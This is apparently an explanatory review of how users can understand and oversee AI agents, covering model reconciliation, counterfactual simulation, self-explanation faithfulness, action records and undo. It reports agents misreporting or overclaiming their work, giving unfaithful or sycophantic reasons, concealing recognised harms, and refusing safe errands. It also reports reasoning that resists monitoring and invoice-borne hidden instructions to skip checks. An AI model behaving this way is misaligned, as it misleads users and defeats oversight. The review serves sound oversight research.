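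A planner is a program that searches for the sequence of actions that reaches a goal at the lowest total cost. Its model of the task contains the starting facts, the goal, and each action's preconditions, effects and cost. The lowest-cost plan in this model may look wasteful to a user who pictures the task differently. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) proposes explaining the plan by correcting the user's picture of the task.

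The software needs the plan, the planner's model and a model of what the user believes. It searches for the fewest corrections to the user's model that would make the plan the cheapest one there. If π is the plan and M the user's model after the corrections, the explanation must satisfy

C(π, M) = C*(M),

where C(π, M) is the plan's cost in that model and C*(M) is the cost of the best plan in it. Every correction comes from the planner's model.

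In one example, a robot has to carry a block to another place. It must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before moving, or it may topple over. A user who doesn't know this expects the robot to pick up the block, move and put it down, so tucking the arm looks pointless to her. The smallest correction that justifies the plan is that moving requires a tucked arm. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso, so she can accept this plan without knowing that the torso must be lowered. But she may be puzzled later if the arm is already tucked and the robot lowers its torso before moving. Listing every difference between the robot's model and the user's would prevent that, but the explanation would be much longer.

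Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) used maps of a disaster site to test the idea in an empirical study, also called *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. They first asked 22 students to explain a route to a teammate whose map was out of date. Students who were not told to be brief mostly marked every difference between the maps, while those asked to use as little information as possible mostly gave the shortest sufficient explanation.

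In a second experiment, 27 people judged whether a robot's routes were the best available. Most of those who asked for an explanation judged correctly, and most participants reported that their trust in the robot had grown. The researchers had warned participants that they would lose 400 points for accepting an impossible route, but included no impossible routes. The experiment therefore shows that people can use map corrections to understand a sound plan, but it does not show whether corrections help them reject an unsound one.

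A robot can also avoid the need for an explanation by doing what the user expects. In this experiment, the robot's best routes had a cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections. Routes that already made sense on the user's map needed no corrections but had a cost of 16. Even then, participants asked for an explanation about a third of the time, which suggests that they could not always see that a route was the best.

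*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) acknowledges that model reconciliation assumes a perfectly rational user, but adds that the resulting explanations have proved useful in many studies anyway. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) questions whether an explanation has to show that a plan is optimal. No algorithm can find the optimal plan in every case for hybrid systems, which combine continuous changes with discrete events.

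Model reconciliation assumes the agent is right, which is a more serious problem for someone judging risk. The firm's owner believes the supplier's account ends in 2417, while the assistant has 8830 from the invoice. The shortest explanation that makes the payment look correct is "The supplier's account now ends in 8830." If a fraudster sent the invoice, this explanation repeats the fraudster's claim. It would still help the owner if the assistant presented it as an assumption for her to check, and named the invoice as its source, instead of presenting it as a correction.

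*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes a wheelchair-mounted robot arm for people with severe motor impairments. The user and the robot can correct each other. When a user asks why the robot cannot do something, a language model compares her question with the robot's list of known objects, the objects it currently detects, and its available and blocked actions. Her question reveals the relevant difference between her beliefs and the robot's information, so nobody has to write down everything she believes.

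The robot might report, for example, that it cannot open a drawer because its records show the drawer as already open. If the user replies that the drawer is closed, the software changes the record. This works well when the robot's sensors are wrong, but a mistaken user could introduce a new error. The user also cannot fill every gap, because teaching the robot a new kind of object or action often requires an expert.

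*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) bases explanations on the alternative the user has in mind. If she asks why a plan does not include some action, the software adds a temporary constraint requiring that action and plans again. She can then compare the cost and consequences of the two plans. The software does not need information about her beliefs to do this.

### Rerunning the scene with a change

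Counterfactual simulation applies a similar test to agents that have no explicit plan. The software changes one feature of a situation, runs the agent again and reports how its actions differ. If a car changes lanes when a van is beside it but stays in its lane when the simulator removes the van, the van was part of the cause.

*Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) describes AXIS, a system in which a language model chooses these tests. AXIS starts with a user's question, such as why a car changed lanes, and a text description of the road and of what the car observed. The language model can instruct a driving simulator to add or remove a vehicle or to make one behave differently, and can query what a vehicle was doing at a given time. The simulator returns the new movements and the car's rewards,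 and the language model drafts an explanation. This cycle runs for up to ten rounds, and then the model writes a final answer from all the results.

In one scenario, a car changed lanes when a second car merged into its path. According to an explanation written with DeepSeek-V3, the first car slowed down significantly when the simulator kept it in its lane, and drove on smoothly without changing lanes when the second car did not merge. The user therefore learns what caused the lane change and what would have happened without it.

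Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS on ten driving scenarios with five language models. Claude 3.5, which wrote none of the explanations, compared each one with an expert's account and rated its correctness from 1 to 5. It also used each explanation to predict the car's goal and next action from four options. The table compares each model's explanations without the simulator and with AXIS.

| Language model | Correctness | Goal predicted | Next action predicted |
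|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |

Correctness rose for all five models and goal prediction improved for four, but prediction of the next action improved for only two. With no explanation, Claude predicted the goal 56% of the time. Four of the five models did not beat that figure when they explained the scene without a simulator, so a fluent account of a log may add little.

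These results are encouraging but not strong. Most of the percentages have standard errors of about ten points, so many of the individual changes could be due to chance. Gyevnár and colleagues also scored AXIS on its best round, which they selected using Claude's own ratings, and this favours AXIS over a single attempt without the simulator. The evaluation had no human participants, and Claude often gave low marks to explanations that omitted exact times and distances, details that human readers might consider superfluous.

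The method needs a simulator that responds as the world would. A developer could rerun the invoice task in a test copy of the bank's form, with the old account number on the invoice. If the assistant entered 2417, the owner would know that it takes the number from the invoice without checking it. She would need several reruns, because a language-model agent may act differently on the same input.

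### The text that language-model agents write

A language model generates a tool call the same way it generates a sentence, by repeatedly calculating what piece of text should come next. The calculation uses billions of numbers set during training, and no programmer has labelled any of them "pay the invoice" or "prefer the account on the invoice". When the owner asks why the assistant chose an account, the software has to prompt the language model to write an answer, because it has no goal tree in which to look one up, no separate scores for speed and fraud risk, and no planning model to compare with hers.

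Such an agent can offer three kinds of text, which differ mainly in when the model writes them. The model writes a stated plan before the work starts, based on the user's request and anything it has already read. An example is "I will find the invoice, match it to the purchase order and pay it." The owner can reject the plan before the agent does harm, or compare it with what the agent does later. But the model writes this plan before the agent opens the invoice, so the plan cannot mention the new account number. The agent may also depart from the plan unless other software enforces it.

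An agent may write visible reasoning between steps, as in the ReAct loop. The model receives this text as input when it generates the next action, so the reasoning can affect what the agent does. If the assistant writes "This account is new, so I should ask", it becomes more likely to ask. However, the invoice and the rest of the input also affect the action directly, and the model may not mention every influence. It could write "The amount matches the purchase order, so I will pay", which is true but omits the account number.

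After an agent finishes a task, its model can summarize what happened by reading the request, the tool calls and their results, or as much of them as still fits in its input. This can save the user from reading a long log, but a summary such as "Paid the supplier's $4,800 invoice" reaches her too late to stop the payment and may repeat any mistake the agent made about who received it. If she asks for reasons, the model can work from the text of the earlier steps but has no stored list of the reasons behind them. Another language model with the same log could write an equally plausible answer.

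A programmer can check a BDI agent's explanation against its goal tree, a reward chart against the stored numbers, and a planner's correction against the task model. They can check a counterfactual claim by rerunning the simulation. For a language-model agent, they can use the action record kept by the surrounding software to confirm that the assistant opened today's invoice before it filled in the form, but not that it paid because the amount matched. Researchers need separate tests of faithfulness to find out whether the stated reason affected the action.

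Designers can still use a language model to word an explanation while taking the facts from another source. Besch and colleagues take them from the robot's records, and Gyevnár and colleagues from a simulator. In the invoice case, ordinary code could look up the account number in the firm's payment history before the assistant submits the form, and display "The firm has never paid this account."

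## Whether an agent's account of itself is true

If the owner asks why the assistant paid the account ending 8830, it may write, "The invoice matched your purchase order, so I used the payment details on it." The assistant could write this whether or not it had compared the new account with the old one.

In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) distinguish plausible explanations, which convince people or resemble human reasoning, from faithful ones, which reflect how the model reached its decision. They doubt that self-explanations are faithful, partly because, they argue, a model has no access to the process behind its decision. Asking for an explanation can also change the decision. Models tend to agree with users and sometimes invent details, which can make an account more convincing without making it truer. The claim about access is disputed, and some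 of the experiments below count against its strongest form.

### Unfaithful reasons, omitted facts and false reports

When an agent explains an action, it can give a reason that did not influence the action, leave out something the user needed to know, or describe work it never did. The table shows how each might happen with the invoice.

| Failure | What the assistant writes | What happened | How to find out |
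|---|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful reason | "I paid today because the invoice is due on Friday" | The word "urgent" in the e-mail prompted the payment, and the due date made no difference | Rerun the task without the word, then with another due date |
| Omitted fact | "I paid the supplier's invoice" | The assistant had read earlier invoices that give a different account | Compare the message with what the assistant read |
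| False report | "I checked the account against earlier invoices" | It never opened them | Look in the action record |

An explanation can be faithful and still omit the important fact. "I used the account number on the invoice" may be why the assistant entered 8830, but the owner doesn't learn from it that the number is new. For her decision about this payment, that omission is worse than a wrong reason. A wrong reason causes harm later, when she uses it to predict what the assistant will do. If she wrongly believes that it pays early only when an invoice is nearly due, she won't expect it to pay next month's "urgent" invoice at once.

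### Testing whether a stated reason mattered

Researchers can test a stated reason by rerunning the task with a changed input, as in counterfactual simulation. If the assistant made a payment but holds it when the word "urgent" is removed, the word affected the decision, and a faithful explanation of the payment would have mentioned it. If changing the due date makes no difference, an explanation that cites the due date is suspect.

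Many experiments apply this idea to multiple-choice questions. A model answers a question, then answers it again with a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that an expert favours option C. If its answer moves to C, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the model's written reasoning mentions the hint. They report

acknowledgement rate = changed answers whose reasoning mentions the hint / all answers the hint changed.

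Young (2026) recounts the earlier experiments in *Lie to Me*. Turpin and colleagues (2023) added biasing features to prompts, including answers suggested by a supposed expert. These features shifted models' answers, but the models did not mention them in their written reasoning. Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut Claude models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, and found that the effect on the answer varied widely by task.

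Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave six kinds of hint to reasoning models, which developers train to write long reasoning before they answer. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Unfaithful reasoning was longer on average than faithful reasoning, so users cannot treat length as a sign of honesty.

A model's overall rate of acknowledging hints can hide large differences between types of hint. Cornish and Rogers (2025) gave 445 logic puzzles to DeepSeek-R1, which acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

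Young's own experiment used 12 models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions seven times, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for 41,832 runs in total. The hints changed 10,276 answers. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and they depended more on a model's family and training than on its size.

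Models acknowledged sycophancy hints, which suggest an answer that the user favours, only 53.9% of the time. If the owner writes "This one looks fine to pay, doesn't it?", the assistant may agree because of her remark but give her other reasons.

Differences of a few percentage points between models mean little, because the rates depend on what researchers count as an acknowledgement. When Young classified the same 10,276 cases with three automatic methods, the rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

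*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tests the reasoning text more directly, by removing one sentence at a time and checking whether the answer changes. For several general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, removing a sentence changed the answer for fewer than 18% of the sentences, and the paper calls such reasoning "decorative". OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which their developers had trained to reason by reinforcement learning, depended much more on their written reasoning. But the tasks were judging the sentiment of short texts and solving school mathematics problems. A capable model may not need written steps for these, so the result may not carry over to a long task in which the agent has to keep track of what it has found.

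### Evidence that explanations predict behaviour

Hint experiments look for failures, and they become less informative as models stop falling for hints. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore measure how far an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. In one of their tasks, a model reads a patient's profile, judges whether the patient has heart disease and explains its judgement. A second model, the predictor, then guesses how the first will judge another patient who differs in one or two features. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. The score is

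gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 70% to 80%, they remove 10 of a possible 30 points of error, so the score is 33%. A score of zero means the explanations did not help, and a negative score means they misled the predictor.

The experiment covered 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases from health, business and ethics. Every model's explanations helped the predictors, with scores from 11% to 37%. The result also held when the predictors read the models' reasoning text instead of explanations written for users.

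Explanations from a different model that had given the same answer helped less than the model's own, even when the other model was stronger. Models therefore seem to have some information about their own decisions that an outsider lacks, which counts against the view that self-explanation is only a guess from the visible text.

Depending on the model, between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, contrary to that principle.

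Herrewijnen and colleagues object to tests that alter the input. A model's answer can change between identical runs, or because someone removed a comma, so a changed answer does not prove that the altered feature was a reason for the original answer. A model may also answer from what it learned in training, even after researchers remove the evidence from the input. Mayne and colleagues meet part of this objection by taking both cases in each pair from real data. But they ran each model only once on each input, so some of the behaviour that explanations failed to predict may have been due to chance.

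Their cases are also much simpler than an agent's work, since each involves one choice between two options. Even at the best score, nearly two-thirds of the predictors' errors remain. The owner could reasonably use the assistant's stated reason as a first guess about how it will treat similar invoices, then test that guess on a few.

### Statements about responsibility

A user may also ask an agent how much it contributed to a result, or how careful it is in general. Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, compared such statements with what agents did over many rounds of a game. They paired up 800 agents, all running Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. In each round, each partner chose how far to advance along nine locations, with the reward and the danger from a predator both increasing at each step. The pair went to the midpoint of their two choices and shared the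 outcome. Each agent then divided the credit or the blame between itself and its partner.

The researchers estimated how much weight each player gave to the partner's outcome when choosing a location. They compared it with the player's bias, or how much more credit the player claimed for successes than blame for failures. Among 764 people who had played the same game, those who gave their partners more weight were less biased (r = −0.25). The correlation for agents was −0.15, and it shrank to a nonsignificant −0.04 when the researchers controlled for the distance between the partners' choices. They conclude that agents' responsibility statements were largely unrelated to their willingness to compromise, and caution against relying on self-reports for oversight.

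The contrast with people is modest, because a correlation of −0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the variation. In their statements, agents, like people, took more responsibility when they had made the riskier choice. These statements reflected who had done what in a round but were a poor guide to how the agents tended to treat a partner. The study covers one fairly old model, and its agents dealt only with each other. Still, it gives the owner little reason to rely on an assistant's assurance that it is "always careful with new payees".

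### Warnings that never reach the user

Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SEAM*, tested agents that operate a computer through its screen and found that many saw a danger, went ahead anyway and did not mention it. Their 600 scenarios are ordinary office errands. In one, an e-mail asks the agent to book a spa session for Mei Lin. The session page gives the water temperature as 40 °C, and another page records that she is 22 weeks pregnant and has been advised to avoid water above 38 °C. Neither page contains a warning, so the agent has to put the two facts together. Two people reviewed a sample of the tasks, and neither would have carried out any of the harmful ones as asked.

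The researchers took the agents' actions from the website's own log. They also made a safe version of each errand, with cooler water in this case, to check that agents did not refuse everything. The table gives results for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and another build of it, labelled 1017.

| Outcome | V4.1-Flash, no reasoning | V4.1-Flash, high reasoning effort | 1017 build, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
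| Took the harmful action and told the user nothing | 76.7% | 50.3% | 14.5% |
| Took the harmful action and told the user | 1.3% | 1.6% | 0.7% |
| Stopped and asked | 15.3% | 32.2% | 52.3% |
| Chose a safe alternative | 5.1% | 6.5% | 9.2% |
| Completed the safe version of the errand | 99.1% | 98.0% | 91.9% |

Reasoning made the agents much safer, but it hardly changed what they told the user when they did act harmfully. In all three conditions, the agents gave no warning for over 90% of their harmful actions.

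Among the runs that ended in harm, the agent had already stated the conflict in its reasoning text in at least 63–69% of cases for V4.1-Flash at high effort and in 81–87% for the 1017 build. One agent noted that an MRI scan is dangerous for a patient with a pacemaker, then confirmed the scan. Two language models classified the text, and the ranges reflect their differences.

Across eight configurations of other models, from DeepSeek, Qwen, GLM and Kimi, agents took the harmful action without naming any risk in 15% to 94% of runs. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, at low reasoning effort, never took the harmful action, and it stopped and named a risk in 90.3% of the harmful errands. But it also stopped over a stated concern in 16.0% of the safe ones.

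A user who already knows of a danger can reduce this problem by mentioning it in the instruction. When Zhou and colleagues added one sentence about the hazard to the user's instruction, the general-purpose open-weight and flagship models took the harmful action in 1.1% to 22.0% of runs, down from 17.5% to 91.6%. The owner could likewise write that the supplier's account number ends in 2417. But this works only for dangers she has thought of, and she needs the agent's explanation most for dangers she hasn't considered.

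### Claims of finished work

An agent's false reports are easier to study than its reasons, because researchers can compare its messages with its recorded actions. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents to review every file in a folder, for example in a security audit of a billing service. The tasks were feasible, all the files fitted within each model's input limit, and the prompt asked the agent to report how it had scoped the review. The researchers counted a file as covered if at least one line unique to it had reached the agent.

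Even by this lenient standard, agents missed at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). In their final messages for those runs, agents claimed a complete review 52.8% of the time, did not mention the gap 27.5% of the time, and admitted it 19.6% of the time. All 12 models misled the user in more than half of their incomplete reviews, from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

The false claims hid real defects, which the researchers had planted in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had covered every file. Agents that admitted gaps missed even more, 76.8%, but their users knew that the work was unfinished.

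Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward reports for looking complete without checking whether the work was done, but they did not test this. They made the reviews demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so the rates should not be applied to a short task such as paying one invoice.

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 reports that coding agents had written for developers in ordinary use and compared them with the agents' records. Of these reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support.

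They also examined 339 such claims that agents had admitted were wrong after a user challenged them. Of these, 69.3% overstated what the agent had achieved. False claims often accompanied real work. One agent pushed a fix for a live service and reported that the service was "deployed and healthy", but the health check it relied on was for the previous version. Another agent added four items to a list of six and reported a total of 14 instead of 10.

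Correcting such an error took a median of three more messages from the user and about six minutes of recorded agent time, but these figures cover only errors that users noticed. A developer can often rerun the program and see that it still fails, while the firm's owner has no such quick test.

Users without access to an agent's records describe similar experiences. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of user-reported failures in work delegated to agents, classified 679 reports, or 10.3%, as cases of an agent misrepresenting what it had done. One user found that an agent had not properly updated one of 15 files, although it had reported doing so. Because people tend to post about failures, this figure does not measure how often agents misreport their work.

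### How much the visible reasoning reveals

A user who can read an agent's reasoning may learn things that its final message leaves out. In Zhou and colleagues' errands, the reasoning would often have shown her the conflict before the agent confirmed the booking. Similarly, Young's keyword search found acknowledgements of hints in about 87.5% of reasoning texts but only 28.6% of final answers. He suggests that models recognise the hints' influence and suppress mention of it in their answers. Answers may also omit it because they are shorter, but in either case a user who sees only the answer doesn't learn of it.

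Reasoning text can help a monitor spot trouble even when it doesn't fully explain what caused an action, but it can also omit the behavior the monitor needs to see. Young reports that Chen, Benton and colleagues found that when training rewarded models for exploiting hints, the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

This text may also be becoming less useful. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its model GPT-6 Astra reports that "monitorability", roughly how well someone reading the model's reasoning can detect concerning behavior, is lower than for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The findings come largely from adversarial tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring. In OpenAI's other evaluations, Astra was less likely than its predecessor to violate security and safety restrictions. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit a model besides reading its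 reasoning.

The overview means that a clean-looking reasoning text is less reassuring from Astra than it was from GPT-5.6 Sol, though it is not evidence that Astra routinely hides things from ordinary users. Gizmodo notes that OpenAI researchers co-authored a 2025 paper that called visible reasoning a valuable but "fragile" means of monitoring, and that OpenAI credits such monitoring with helping it reduce misbehaviour. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra itself than about the possibility that other companies would extend a design technique used in it until people could no longer read models' reasoning at all.

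### What a user can infer

Herrewijnen and colleagues want self-explanations to be faithful and actionable, meaning they help people make better decisions and act on them. They hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. Yet they also recommend treating self-explanations as arguments for a person to evaluate, which might bring out assumptions, uncertainties and alternatives. For agents that act on their own, they think self-explanations can be useful for later audits and for challenging decisions, if they are independently verified.

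The demand for faithfulness is right when the owner wants to predict how the assistant will handle the next invoice, but too strict when she is judging the current one. If the assistant writes that earlier invoices name a different account, she can check this and call the supplier. The fact is useful to her even if it didn't influence the assistant.

A warning is usually worth acting on, even from an agent that gives many false alarms, because a call is far less trouble for her than a theft. Suppose that 1% of payments are wrong and that the assistant warns as often as Claude Opus 5.5 did in the errands, in 90.3% of bad cases and 16.0% of good ones. After a warning, the chance that the payment is wrong rises from 1% to about 5.4%.

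How much silence should reassure her depends on the agent. If the assistant behaved like DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash without reasoning, it would go ahead without a warning in 76.7% of bad cases and about 99% of good ones, so its silence would lower the chance of a bad payment only from 1% to 0.8%. At the 1017 build's rates, the chance would fall to about 0.16%, still above the owner's 0.1% threshold for an irrevocable payment. Claude Opus 5.5's silence would be much more reassuring, but only about dangers visible on the pages it had opened. It could not warn her that the account had changed if it had never opened the earlier invoices.

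A report of completed work deserves similar caution. In Smyth and colleagues' file reviews, agents admitted a gap in 152 of the 1,140 runs. Of the other 988, only 366 had covered every file, so a user who assumed a review was complete because the agent admitted no gap would have been right at most 37% of the time. The owner can use the assistant's account alone to learn what to check and to form a rough expectation of how the assistant will act next time. But the assistant's statement that it checked the account number is not enough for her to treat the number as checked.

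## Previews, records and undo

A developer asks a coding agent to delete the temporary files left over from earlier builds and then rebuild the program. The agent proposes the command "make clean && make", which follows instructions in a project file called the Makefile. Those instructions differ between projects, so the same command can delete only temporary files in one project and the source code and saved history of changes in another.

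*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to show that a command's text can be poor evidence of its effect. In the paper's tests, software that approved commands based on their observed effects missed less harm than software that approved them based on their text. A person who reads only the command has the same difficulty. The agent's explanation may not help her, because an agent that had not read the Makefile could write "this removes the temporary files" in both projects.

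The user can get better evidence from the software that carries out the action, but coding agents often don't pass it on. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files, and counts uninformative approval prompts as a cause in 31. The prompts showed commands but not which files the commands would change.

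### Before the action

The simplest preview is a list of changes. Software can produce one from the request when the request contains everything that will change. An edit to a document contains the new text, and a payment form contains the amount and the account. The firm's owner can read "$4,800 to the account ending 8830" in a few seconds, though a list of 200 edited files would take her much longer. Such a list cannot cover effects that depend on something outside the request, such as the contents of a Makefile.

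A trial run can reveal some of these effects. The software runs the command on a copy of the project and compares the copy before and after. The developer would see that the source code was gone, but he has to wait for the run and then read the comparison. Wu and colleagues point out that a command may behave differently the next time if its effects depend on the time, on chance or on its surroundings. They also warn that a trial run actually executes the command. If the command sends a message to another company's server, deleting the copy will not bring the message back.

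A trial run has to block or imitate outside services, so it reveals less about payments. A trial of the invoice payment could show that the assistant enters 8830 and that an imitation bank accepts the number, but the result would be the same whether the account belonged to the supplier or to a thief.

A staged draft is the actual result of the agent's work, held back until the user accepts it. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that works this way. It stores the agent's changes separately and leaves the original files unchanged, but the agent sees the files as if its changes had taken effect. The agent cannot accept its own changes. At the end, the user sees which files the agent added, modified, deleted or renamed, and accepts or discards the changes.

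Accepting a draft doesn't run the command again, so the result cannot differ from what the user reviewed. She also reads one list of net changes instead of judging every command. The list leaves out changes that were later reversed, such as a file that the agent created and then deleted.

Zhong and colleagues tried the system on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In eight, the agent noticed the damage and reversed it. In the other three, the agent treated the changes as part of the task, but the system still held them back for the user to review. The user could therefore have rejected the damage, but the test does not show whether she would have spotted it in the list.

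Staging also cannot protect a secret, because once an agent or attacker has read a password, that can't be undone. Zhong and colleagues therefore have the system ask the user before the agent opens sensitive files. In their example, a routine-looking build command runs a malicious component that reads the user's private login key. A list of changed files would not include the theft, because reading a file doesn't change it.

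### While the agent works

A live view shows the screen or the current step as the agent works. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a large technology firm use an agent that operates a web browser. The browser was visible beside a written log of the agent's steps. One participant, who was ordering food, believed a log entry that the agent had added three items to the cart, although the cart in the browser contained two.

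The correct information was on the screen, but the participant had to count to use it. Omissions are harder to see. In another task, the agent had to find every tuna appetizer on a recipe site, and five of ten attempts gave a wrong result. In most of those five, the agent had not scrolled to the examples in the appetizer section, although the section's heading was visible. A viewer would have seen the agent reading recipes, but nothing on the screen would have shown that it had missed some.

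A live view requires the user's attention for as long as the agent runs, which removes much of the reason for delegating. Eight of the 12 participants said they would rather leave the agent working and come back to review. Watching also may not help users much. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison of ways to oversee agents that operate computers, in which the choice of method had more effect on how many problematic actions users were exposed to than on their ability to correct them.

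The assistant might fill in and submit the bank's form within a second or two. The owner could catch the new account number in a live view only if the assistant paused before submitting, and during that pause she could read a preview instead.

### An action record that a layperson can follow

Users can read an action record after the event, and it doesn't depend on the agent's own account, which may be false. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what an investigator needs to reconstruct an incident, including the developer's and the user's instructions, any outside content the model received, the model's outputs and tool calls, the tools' responses and errors, and the time of each event. The list also includes the state of each tool before, during and after the agent used it, such as the contents of a shopping cart. With a record of the cart, the person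 who ordered food could have found the missing item without watching the browser.

The owner needs to see only the few events that changed something or supplied a fact, in order and in plain words, with the original material one click away. The table shows such a record, with invented times.

| Time | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 9:02 | Request to pay the supplier's invoice | Typed by the owner |
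| 9:03 | Assistant opened an e-mail and its attached invoice | Mail server; saved copy with the sender's full address |
| 9:04 | Assistant entered the account ending 8830 in the bank's form | Same number on the attached invoice; no earlier payment to it |
| 9:05 | Owner pressed "allow" | Saved image of the prompt she saw |
| 9:05 | Bank accepted a payment of $4,800 | Bank's confirmation number; balance before and after |

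The owner can tell from this record that the account number came from an e-mail attachment rather than from her. She can check the sender's address for a misspelling. The saved prompt shows what she knew when she approved the payment, which may matter if she and the bank later disagree about who should bear the loss.

The source column matters even more for instructions. If the invoice contained hidden instructions to skip the assistant's usual checks, the record should list the attachment as their source. Otherwise, a reader might mistake them for part of the owner's request.

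The table has no entry for opening earlier invoices. That is evidence that the assistant didn't open them, provided the software recorded every file the assistant opened. A record should therefore state what it covers. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a log made of browser snapshots, which may not show that someone agreed to a data-collection policy in an earlier session.

The software also has to keep the record where the agent cannot change it. Many programmers rely on Git, which saves a project's history. Zhong and colleagues note that Git stores this history in an ordinary folder, which an agent can delete or overwrite.

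Raw logs are much longer than this table. In a study for *Atlas* (2026), a tool for reviewing agents' work, research agents ran for 84 minutes on average and left about 170 items per run, including the papers they had retrieved. Reading them all at 20 seconds each would take almost an hour. Participants in a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues complained of wordy, repetitive text and screenshots, and one said it was hard to go back after missing a point.

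Better displays help people find facts in a log. In *AgentGUI* (2026), eight people answered questions about agents' records with 93% accuracy using a purpose-built display and 80% using the agent's standard dashboard. In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), 20 people understood what an agent had done and located its errors faster and more accurately with a visual layout than with the agent's native log.

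These participants answered set questions, so they knew what to look for. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked 12 people to decide whether an agent's answer was correct, which is harder. Their new display listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their final accuracy hardly improved. These studies suggest that a good layout would help the owner find out where an account number came from, but might not prompt her to check. They are small, though, and several recruited people who already knew agents well.

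### Receipts and undo

A receipt is a short confirmation from the system that carried out an action, such as the bank's notice that it has sent $4,800 to the account ending 8830. The owner can read it in seconds, and it is better evidence than the assistant's message that the payment "went through", because it comes from the bank. However, it does not show whether the account belongs to the supplier, and it arrives only after the payment.

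An undo button may restore less than the user expects. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, distinguishes between restoring the agent's stored information, compensating for a half-finished task, and reversing an outside effect such as a payment or deletion. Only 27 of the 435 works it covers offer any of these, and reversing outside effects is the rarest.

According to *Revisable by Design* (2026), software can always return an agent's context (the text the model works from) to an earlier point by removing what came later, but it can only partly reverse changes to the outside world. For example, *ChronoMem* (2026) notes that the "rewind" function in Google's toolkit for building agents returns a session to an earlier request without restoring outside systems.

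If the owner rewinds the assistant to a point before the payment, the money does not come back, but the assistant loses its record of sending it and may pay again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a demonstration of this kind of double payment.

For effects outside the system, designers often borrow compensating actions from database research. *POLAR* (2026) traces the idea to work by Garcia-Molina and Salem in 1987. The designer pairs each step of a task with one that offsets it, such as a refund for a payment or a cancellation for a booking. If the task fails, the software runs the offsetting steps in reverse order. But a compensating action can itself fail or need someone else's consent. For example, a thief who received a payment will not refund it, and apologizing for an e-mail does not remove it from the recipient's inbox.

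An agent's software often cannot roll back an action's effects on other people's systems. This is a reason to hold such actions as drafts and label them as irreversible, since a user can tolerate far less risk of error when she cannot get her money back. Undo is still worth providing for files, calendars and drafts, which the software controls.

Even for files, recovery often fails today. Of the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the user had recovered, 31% were easy to repair, 29% took considerable effort, and 40% involved some permanent loss. People are more likely to report disasters than near misses, so the true share of permanent losses may be lower. Git would not have prevented all of these losses, because it doesn't track files outside the project or files the user has told it to ignore, which are often sensitive.

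Undoing a change takes little reading, but the user has to notice the problem first. In the cases where Zhong and colleagues knew whether and when the affected users found out about the harm, users found out only later in 10% and never in another 8%. If they find out late, restoring a whole disk to last week's state may discard a week of their own work.

### Visibility into AI agents

The owner's record covers only what her own software can detect. The bank may not know that an agent filled in the form, and a regulator cannot tell how many such payments agents make. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) assesses three measures that would give outsiders more visibility, which it defines as information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used.

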